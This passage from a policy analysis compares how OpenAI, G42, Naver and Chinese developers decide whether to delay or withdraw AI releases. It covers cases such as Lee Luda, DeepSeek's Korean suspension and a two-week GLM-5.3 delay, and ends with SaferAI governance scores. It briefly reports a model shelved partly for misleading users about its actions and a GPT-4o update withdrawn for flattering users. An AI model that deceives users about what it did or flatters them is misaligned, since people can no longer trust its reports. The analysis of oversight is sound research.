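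Naver's first framework hints that the company changed its models for safety reasons. A passage on delaying deployment until risks are lower gives "AI safety updates on HyperCLOVA X models" as an example of a technical measure. The framework also describes a public event in April 2024 at which participants attacked language models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, discrimination and disinformation, and got them to give unethical answers. Naver probably fixed some of what the participants found. But the framework doesn't give test results from before and after the updates, or identify any launch that Naver delayed for them.

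Naver also has a Self-Regulation Committee, which reviews how its platform treats users and sellers. In its second annual report, the committee asked for clearer accountability and governance principles on AI safety, according to AI매터스's *Naver Releases Annual Report on AI Safety and Commerce Improvements*. The three layers in the 2026 framework may partly be a response to that request. If so, an advisory body changed a policy that can affect many later products, rather than a particular release.

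### Postponed projects at LG and a withdrawn chatbot

Postponed projects partly explain LG AI Research's missing remedies in 2025. An assessor may have asked for some of those postponements, but it is at least as likely that a team lost its budget or its data arrived late. In that case, the remedies are missing because of the delay and did not cause it. Without a reason for each postponement, it is unclear whether an assessor caused any of them.

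SK Telecom describes a decision step that products must pass before deployment. An example of a product that failed this step, even an old and minor one, would be better evidence that the step affects releases than another description of the process.

The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched a chatbot called Lee Luda in December 2020 and took it offline about three weeks later, in the country's best-known withdrawal of an AI product. The chatbot had made hateful remarks about sexual minorities, and users discovered that the company had trained it on private messages from another of its apps. The country's privacy commission later imposed penalties of about 103 million won, more than three times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. The company released a revised version in 2022.

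Scatter Lab itself decided to withdraw the chatbot, partly for users' safety. But it acted after an outcry from users and the press, so the case is weak evidence that anyone inside the company could have stopped the launch in December. It is better evidence that a small company will withdraw a product quickly when the damage is public.

### How a privacy regulator stopped DeepSeek downloads

The best-documented restriction on a Chinese model in South Korea came from a regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. After DeepSeek's app became popular there in January 2025, the commission asked the company how it handled users' data. DeepSeek conceded that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law and, on the commission's recommendation, suspended new downloads on 15 February.

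The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, without their consent, to companies in China and the United States. Some of the data, including what users typed into the chatbot, had gone to ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. DeepSeek changed its privacy terms, and the app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April. Italy's data protection authority had acted before the commission, ordering DeepSeek in January to stop processing Italians' data.

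The Korean case has a date, a named body, a clear change and a stated reason. But the commission was outside the company, and its concern was data protection. The restriction was also narrow, since people who already had the app could keep using it, the website stayed open, and anyone could still download the weights. Suspending the app would therefore have done very little to stop someone from using the model to help make a weapon.

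The commission could move quickly because DeepSeek had probably broken a specific law that the commission enforces. No Korean authority had a comparable rule for dangerous capabilities, and the AI Basic Act has not clearly created one. A worrying test result might therefore lead only to discussion, even though a regulator can change a release within weeks over a privacy policy.

### Chinese launches that waited for the state

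Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, but most people needed an invitation to use it until 31 August, when the first group of Chinese chatbots received approval and Baidu opened it to the general public. The delay was mainly legal, since Baidu could launch once it had permission. It is strong evidence that the state can veto a release, but it provides no evidence that a safety committee can. Baidu may well have used the five months to make the chatbot safer, and some of the changes that officials wanted, such as fewer discriminatory answers, would count as safety improvements.

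The commerce ministry's export registration could cause similar delays. MiniMax registered some unreleased models in October 2026 but did not say that registration had delayed a launch.

Political content has led to faster withdrawals. In 2017, Tencent removed two chatbots from its messaging service QQ after users shared the chatbots' unpatriotic answers. In February 2023, a Hangzhou start-up suspended its chatbot ChatYuan within days of launch, after the chatbot called Russia's war in Ukraine a war of aggression and gave pessimistic answers about the Chinese economy. These companies can clearly withdraw a product quickly, and a safety leader could in principle use the same procedures for a different danger. But a manager who acts within hours to avoid trouble with the authorities may not act as quickly on a test result that nobody outside the company has seen.

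During the national university entrance examination in June 2025, several Chinese chatbots, including Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, stopped answering questions about photographs of exam papers. The companies suspended this popular feature for a few days to prevent cheating, apparently with success, but the restriction did not depend on a safety body's finding about a model.

### Features restricted after launch

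ByteDance has restricted at least two products for reasons closer to safety. In February 2026, it stopped letting users upload photographs of real people for its video model Seedance 2.0 to imitate. A well-known Chinese technology reviewer had found that the model could produce something very like his voice from a picture of his face. ByteDance's testers had either missed this or found it and not prevented the launch. The case suggests that the company can respond quickly to a specific danger, but it offers little evidence that its assessors can hold a model back before launch.

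The other product was an assistant that could operate a smartphone's apps for the phone's owner. ByteDance introduced it with the phone maker ZTE in December 2025 and said within days that it would limit the assistant's use in financial apps, some games and schemes that reward users for activity. An agent with access to a bank account is a security risk. But the owners of large apps, including WeChat's owner Tencent, had also begun to resist the assistant, and they had commercial reasons to keep a competitor's agent out. It is unclear how much each consideration mattered.

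Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it could carry out a rollback and had tested the procedure, but it gave no example of having needed it. In answer to the same question, OpenAI cited its withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much.

### Safety tests in Chinese model reports

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published an article about it in *Nature* that September. The article includes safety tests of the model with and without the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service. DeepSeek rated the model moderately safe without the filter, at about the level of an early version of GPT-4o, and considerably safer with it.

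The comparison of results with and without the filter is useful, but it appeared eight months after R1's release, so readers can't tell which results DeepSeek had before launch. The improvement also applies only where the filter runs. Anyone who downloads R1's published weights gets the model without a filter unless they add one.

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had released the same version of its latest flagship model that went through the final safety evaluations. OpenAI gave the same answer, but added that it had tested an earlier version and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. Releasing the tested version is good practice because the results then apply to the model people use. It also means that the final tests led to no changes in the model. Zhipu may have fixed any problems in earlier rounds, or the final tests may have been a formality.

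### Withheld weights and the GLM-5.3 delay

Chinese developers sometimes keep a model's weights private, which limits misuse whatever the motive. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but when it launched the large Qwen3-Max in September 2025, it offered the model only through its own services, probably to earn money from its best model. DeepSeek reportedly had trouble training R1's successor on Huawei's chips, so the long wait for that model also had little to do with caution.

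Among the Chinese, Gulf and Korean cases, Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 comes closest to a documented decision to change a release for safety, because the company cited the model's skill at hacking before it published the weights. Two weeks is a noticeable delay in a market where competitors release models every month.

Z.ai is not known to have named the body that decided to delay the model's release by two weeks, so the decision may have come from a safety team, the chief executive or the marketing department. Marketing could have been involved because announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release today also advertises the model. The delay also had a fixed length. Two weeks may give software companies time to fix flaws if they get access to the model or its findings, but the model will be just as capable afterwards. A stricter condition would have tied publication to a result,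 for example that particular flaws had been fixed or that a safeguard still worked after retraining.

| Release | What changed | Who or what prompted it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), August 2026 | Weights delayed by two weeks | Z.ai's own assessment | Safety |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance), February 2026 | No photographs of real people | A reviewer's discovery | Privacy and impersonation |
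| Phone assistant (ByteDance), December 2025 | Limits in financial apps and some games | Security concerns and resistance from other apps | Mixed |
| Qwen and Doubao, June 2025 | No help with photographs of exam papers | The national examination | Cheating |
| DeepSeek app in South Korea, February 2025 | No new downloads until late April | Korean privacy commission | Data protection |
| Successor to R1 (DeepSeek), 2025 | Launch delayed | Reported trouble with chips | Technical |
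| Ernie Bot (Baidu), 2023 | Public launch waited until August | State approval | Legal |
| ChatYuan, February 2023 | Service suspended | Political answers | Censorship |
| Lee Luda (Scatter Lab), January 2021 | Service withdrawn | Users and the press | Hate speech and privacy |

### How to read silence

It is tempting to conclude that safety bodies at these companies never stop anything. Some simple arithmetic shows why that would be premature. Suppose a safety body delays one release in ten, and outsiders hear about one delay in ten. Each release then has a 1% chance of producing a public case. Over 20 releases, the chance of hearing about no delay at all is:

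0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

So even a fairly active safety body would usually appear to have done nothing. If the company announced every delay, the chance of silence would fall to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Silence is much stronger evidence that the body delayed nothing when a company normally discloses such decisions, and none of the Chinese, Gulf or Korean developers has promised to do so.

Developers have understandable reasons not to disclose the projects they cancel. A cancelled project embarrasses the team that built it and may worry investors, and a precise account of the danger could help someone reproduce it. Companies also never announce most of their experimental models, so outsiders have no missed launch date to notice. If G42's committees reject a project before training, it may exist only as a plan and a few slides.

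A respected safety body may also rarely have to refuse a release. If product managers expect it to reject a model with poor safeguards, they will fix the model first or not submit it. A powerless committee would have the same record, because it approves whatever managers submit. Counting the models that changed between the first review and the launch would help to tell the two apart, since a committee that managers take seriously should cause at least some revisions.

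Another innocent explanation is that some models are too weak to trigger a restriction, such as one on models able to help with biological weapons. This probably accounts for much of the lack of known cases at G42 and the Korean companies, whose models have generally been weaker than the leading American and Chinese ones. It has been less convincing for the strongest Chinese developers since Z.ai's own assessment of GLM-5.3. Weak capability also explains only why a model didn't reach a capability threshold. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misled users about its actions, which a much weaker model can also do.

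Public safety grades don't establish whether a safety body changed a release. In July 2026, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral each received an F in a safety comparison of nine companies, and Anthropic had the best grade, a C+ (이, 2026, *세계 AI 기업 안전 성적표…9개 기업 중 'C+'가 최고점*). The F is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek has strong internal checks, but it is not evidence that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has never held back a model, since he could do that without a committee, a policy or a public announcement.

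Outside testers could supply some of the missing information, although they have also withheld results. The Korean AI Safety Institute kept its test results private from its launch in November 2024 until June 2026, when ZDNet Korea reported that it would gradually publish them, including results for open-source models. Newsway reported in October that Naver and Kakao were combining their own assessments with outside checks. If an outside tester published results for both the pre-release version and the one customers received, readers could see whether the model had changed, but they would still need the company to explain who had insisted on the change.

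## One test result traced through each system

Public cases are scarce, so an invented one is probably the best way to compare these systems. Suppose a company plans to launch a chatbot in two weeks. Its testers find that the model seems to substantially help people with little training make a biological weapon. The safety lead asks for a delay. The head of product thinks the tests are inconclusive and wants to keep the date. The model will run on the company's own servers, so the company could withdraw it after launch.

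At OpenAI, the dispute would reach the chief executive, who could launch anyway. At G42, a committee could apparently refuse approval, but outsiders can't tell whether its refusal would stand. Naver's directors could settle the dispute if someone brought it to them. The Chinese industry commitments don't assign the decision to anyone.

### OpenAI: the chief executive settles it

The testers' results would go to the Safety Advisory Group, which would compare them with OpenAI's "High" threshold. As METR quotes it, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so the head of product couldn't cite other chatbots that already give the same advice as evidence that the model is below the threshold. Pointing to competitors might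 work better later, since OpenAI may relax its safeguards if one of them has released a comparably dangerous model.

Inconclusive tests might not help the head of product either. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI calls the threshold finding a "holistic judgment" and notes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. It did so in August 2026 for the hacking abilities of Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites evaluations from the previous few days and a conclusion reached the night before, so two weeks should be long enough for a finding.

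A finding of "High" wouldn't delay the launch by itself. People would then discuss whether the filters and monitoring work instead of what the model can do. If the advisory group recommended a delay, OpenAI's leadership could reject the recommendation, and the head of product would need to persuade only one person to do that.

The chief executive would then have to accept the remaining risk, and OpenAI would have to document why it was acceptable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If the chief executive had recorded a plausible justification, OpenAI would probably not be fined.

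The directors could still reverse the decision. But the *Preparedness Framework* sets no deadline for telling them that the chief executive has rejected a recommendation, so they might find out after the launch. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

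### G42: a refusal with ways around it

The test result closely fits G42's biological threshold, which covers help for someone with "only introductory biology experience". If the safeguards fell short, G42 would have to restrict deployment. Under its October 2025 workflow, independent teams would test the model, two committees would review it, and someone would have to sign off before release. The safety lead could ask the committees to withhold approval, which would presumably delay the launch.

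The head of product may have more influence over this process than a reader would guess from the committees' titles, because G42 has business leaders set the acceptance criteria for AI systems in the same workflow. If those criteria included no limit on help with weapons, the head of product could argue that the model had passed. The framework's threshold should take priority over a business unit's criteria, but someone would have to insist on that.

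If the committees refused, the head of product could request an exception under the enterprise risk rules, though G42 doesn't disclose who grants exceptions. A launch to selected customers might also satisfy the duty to restrict deployment. The safety lead might accept this, since a few vetted hospitals pose much less danger than anonymous members of the public.

The published rules don't cover an appeal by the head of product to Peng Xiao, the chief executive. They leave open whether he may overrule a committee and whether the launch would wait for his answer.

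### Naver: the directors, if the case reaches them

Naver's framework is for services, so its AI Safety Center would first have to fit a finding about a model into it. The finding belongs in the category for harm to the life and physical safety of members of society. A general chatbot with a broad range of uses needs suitable safety measures in advance, but the matrix doesn't require a delay. The head of product could add a filter and declare the measures complete. Naver doesn't publish the safety standards that would determine whether the filter was good enough.

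The safety lead could quote the 2024 framework's rule that deployment of such a model must wait for more safeguards. The head of product would reply, probably correctly, that version 2.0 has replaced that rule. METR's December 2025 comparison lists Naver among nine developers with conditions for halting a deployment, but it predates version 2.0.

If they still disagreed, the centre could ask the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer or the risk management working group to take the case to the board. There would be enough time even if the two sides argued for a week and the working group took another three days, because the directors could meet at three days' notice, one day before the launch. They could order a delay, and their decision would be final.

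But Naver has published no rule requiring anyone to refer the case. If nobody referred it, the chief executive would normally decide, and the launch date would stand unless she changed it.

### A Chinese signatory: no rule for the dispute

A company that signed the Chinese industry commitments has promised to have experts attack its models before release. Under the text published by CnAISDA, these experts should concentrate on a large model's general abilities and its performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The text does not list biological weapons, so the company in this example has already done more than the testing commitment specifically requires.

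The result would presumably reach the safety leader, who could point out that the model fails to meet the company's own risk baseline, if that baseline covers weapons. The text includes no veto, no duty to wait and no procedure for settling a dispute between the safety leader and the head of product. Signatories do promise to set clear responsibilities for emergencies, but only for those that affect infrastructure, such as a server break-in.

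The safety leader might get help from an ethics committee or the cyberspace regulator. The committee, if the company has one, could suspend the project, provided someone told it about the result. The regulator could refuse to approve the chatbot, but might already have approved it on the basis of tests that a dangerous model can pass. The chief executive would most likely decide, as in other disputes between senior staff.

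An individual signatory may well have better rules than those in the shared text. Zhipu says it would notify an authority about a model above its threshold for unacceptable risk, and its delay of GLM-5.3 suggests that concerns about misuse can affect when it releases a model.

### Answers to the six questions

In this table, "not disclosed" means the company's published rules, or the shared text in the Chinese case, don't give an answer, though there may be an internal one.

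| Question | OpenAI | G42 | Naver | Chinese signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | Engineers, then the Safety Advisory Group | Developers and independent teams, then two committees | Service teams and the AI Safety Center | A specialised safety team and expert testers |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The committees or the Responsible AI Team; final sign-off not disclosed | The board, if the case reaches it; otherwise normally the chief executive | Not disclosed |
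| Who can overrule the deciders? | The board of directors | Not disclosed | The full board can overrule its committee | Not disclosed within the company; the regulator can refuse a public service in mainland China |
| Who appoints the deciders? | The board appoints the chief executive | Not disclosed | Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive | Not disclosed |
| Who outside learns of it? | The EU's AI Office, and the public for major deployments | The UAE government; department and timing not disclosed | Not disclosed for individual cases | The public, as far as the company discloses |
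| What happens when they disagree? | The chief executive can reject the safety advice | Not disclosed for launches | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The companies also differ in what happens if nobody makes a decision. At OpenAI and G42, a launch needs someone's approval, so indecision delays it. At Naver and the Chinese signatory, no published rule makes the launch wait until the dispute ends, so a head of product could get the launch through by prolonging the dispute for two weeks.

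### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

In their study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, divided into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion, a framework could earn 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One researcher made the first assessment of governance, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider".

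The total scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. This is not very surprising, because the researchers were measuring young policies against the practices of much older industries. Governance had the most room for quick improvement. A company that copied the best provision on each governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

| Company | Governance score in the main results | Governance score in the appendix | Management risk committee | Board-level oversight |
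|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 49% | 0% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 42% | 90% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 39% | 0% | 90% |
| Naver | 17% | 17% | 0% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | About 20% | 0% | 0% |

The study's discussion section uses the appendix totals, including 42% for G42. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy, but it probably comes from G42's internal audit score, which they give as 50% in the appendix, 25% in one passage and 10% in another. Internal audit makes up a tenth of the governance total, so changing 50% to 10% lowers the total from 42% to 38%. The four-point difference is small, but it is a good reason not to attach much importance to G42's three-point lead over OpenAI.

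G42 scored 90% on the management committee criterion because it had created the Frontier AI Governance Board, a dedicated group of executives. Most of the other companies scored zero because their frameworks described no such group. The researchers treated OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as an advisory body, so it didn't count here but received 90% on a different criterion. The distinction is reasonable, but G42's board had no clear power to block a release. G42 has also apparently replaced the board since, so its score may be out of date.

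Naver and OpenAI each scored 90% for board-level oversight, although Naver's board makes the final decision on cases that reach it, while OpenAI's can reverse a decision by the chief executive. This criterion is worth a tenth of the governance total, so it contributes nine of Naver's 17 points, based on roughly one sentence in the 2024 framework.

These scores don't predict who would win the dispute over the launch. The researchers assessed what companies had promised, not whether the promises were well designed or kept. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising in its framework to share evaluation results. A company could also earn marks for a threshold that was too high to catch anything.

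Some of the scores are out of date as well. Naver's 2024 framework scored 90% for its evaluation schedule, which version 2.0 dropped. Naver would probably keep its marks for board oversight, since its directors still make the final decision. The study includes no Chinese companies because none had published a framework to score.

### Do companies under less pressure promise more?

Stelling and colleagues found that 24 of the 65 top scores went to companies outside what they call the "frontier five" (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

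The second idea is plausible, because a company can easily promise to withhold a dangerous model if it doesn't expect to build one soon. G42 seems to fit, since it has a high governance score and its models are weaker than the leading American ones.

However, the study's figures give the idea little support. The seven companies outside the frontier five have 24 top scores, but would have about 38 if top scores were spread evenly across all twelve companies, ignoring ties. Their average total score is 15%, compared with 25% for the frontier five. The evidence on governance is more mixed, as the frontier five have a higher average (25% against 20%) but a lower median (16% against 22%).

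The comparison also leaves out at least six companies outside the frontier five that signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework. Including them would make companies under less pressure look even less willing to commit.

Another possible explanation for G42's high score is that its advisers knew what SaferAI thinks a good framework should contain. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and the criteria come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The researchers also suggest elsewhere that developers of weaker models may face less outside pressure to publish detailed safety policies. But low pressure could then explain both G42's many promises and Cohere's few, so the theory is hard to test with these scores.

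Changes over time fit the theory somewhat better. Anthropic, which competes at the frontier, dropped its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026 and cited competitors as a reason. But five months later Naver, which is outside the frontier five, removed its written rule against deploying the most dangerous systems.

A better test would compare promises with conduct. G42 scored 90% on external audit, the highest of any company, for promising annual outside audits. The first audit was due around February 2026, and G42 could show that it is acting on its promise by publishing the result.
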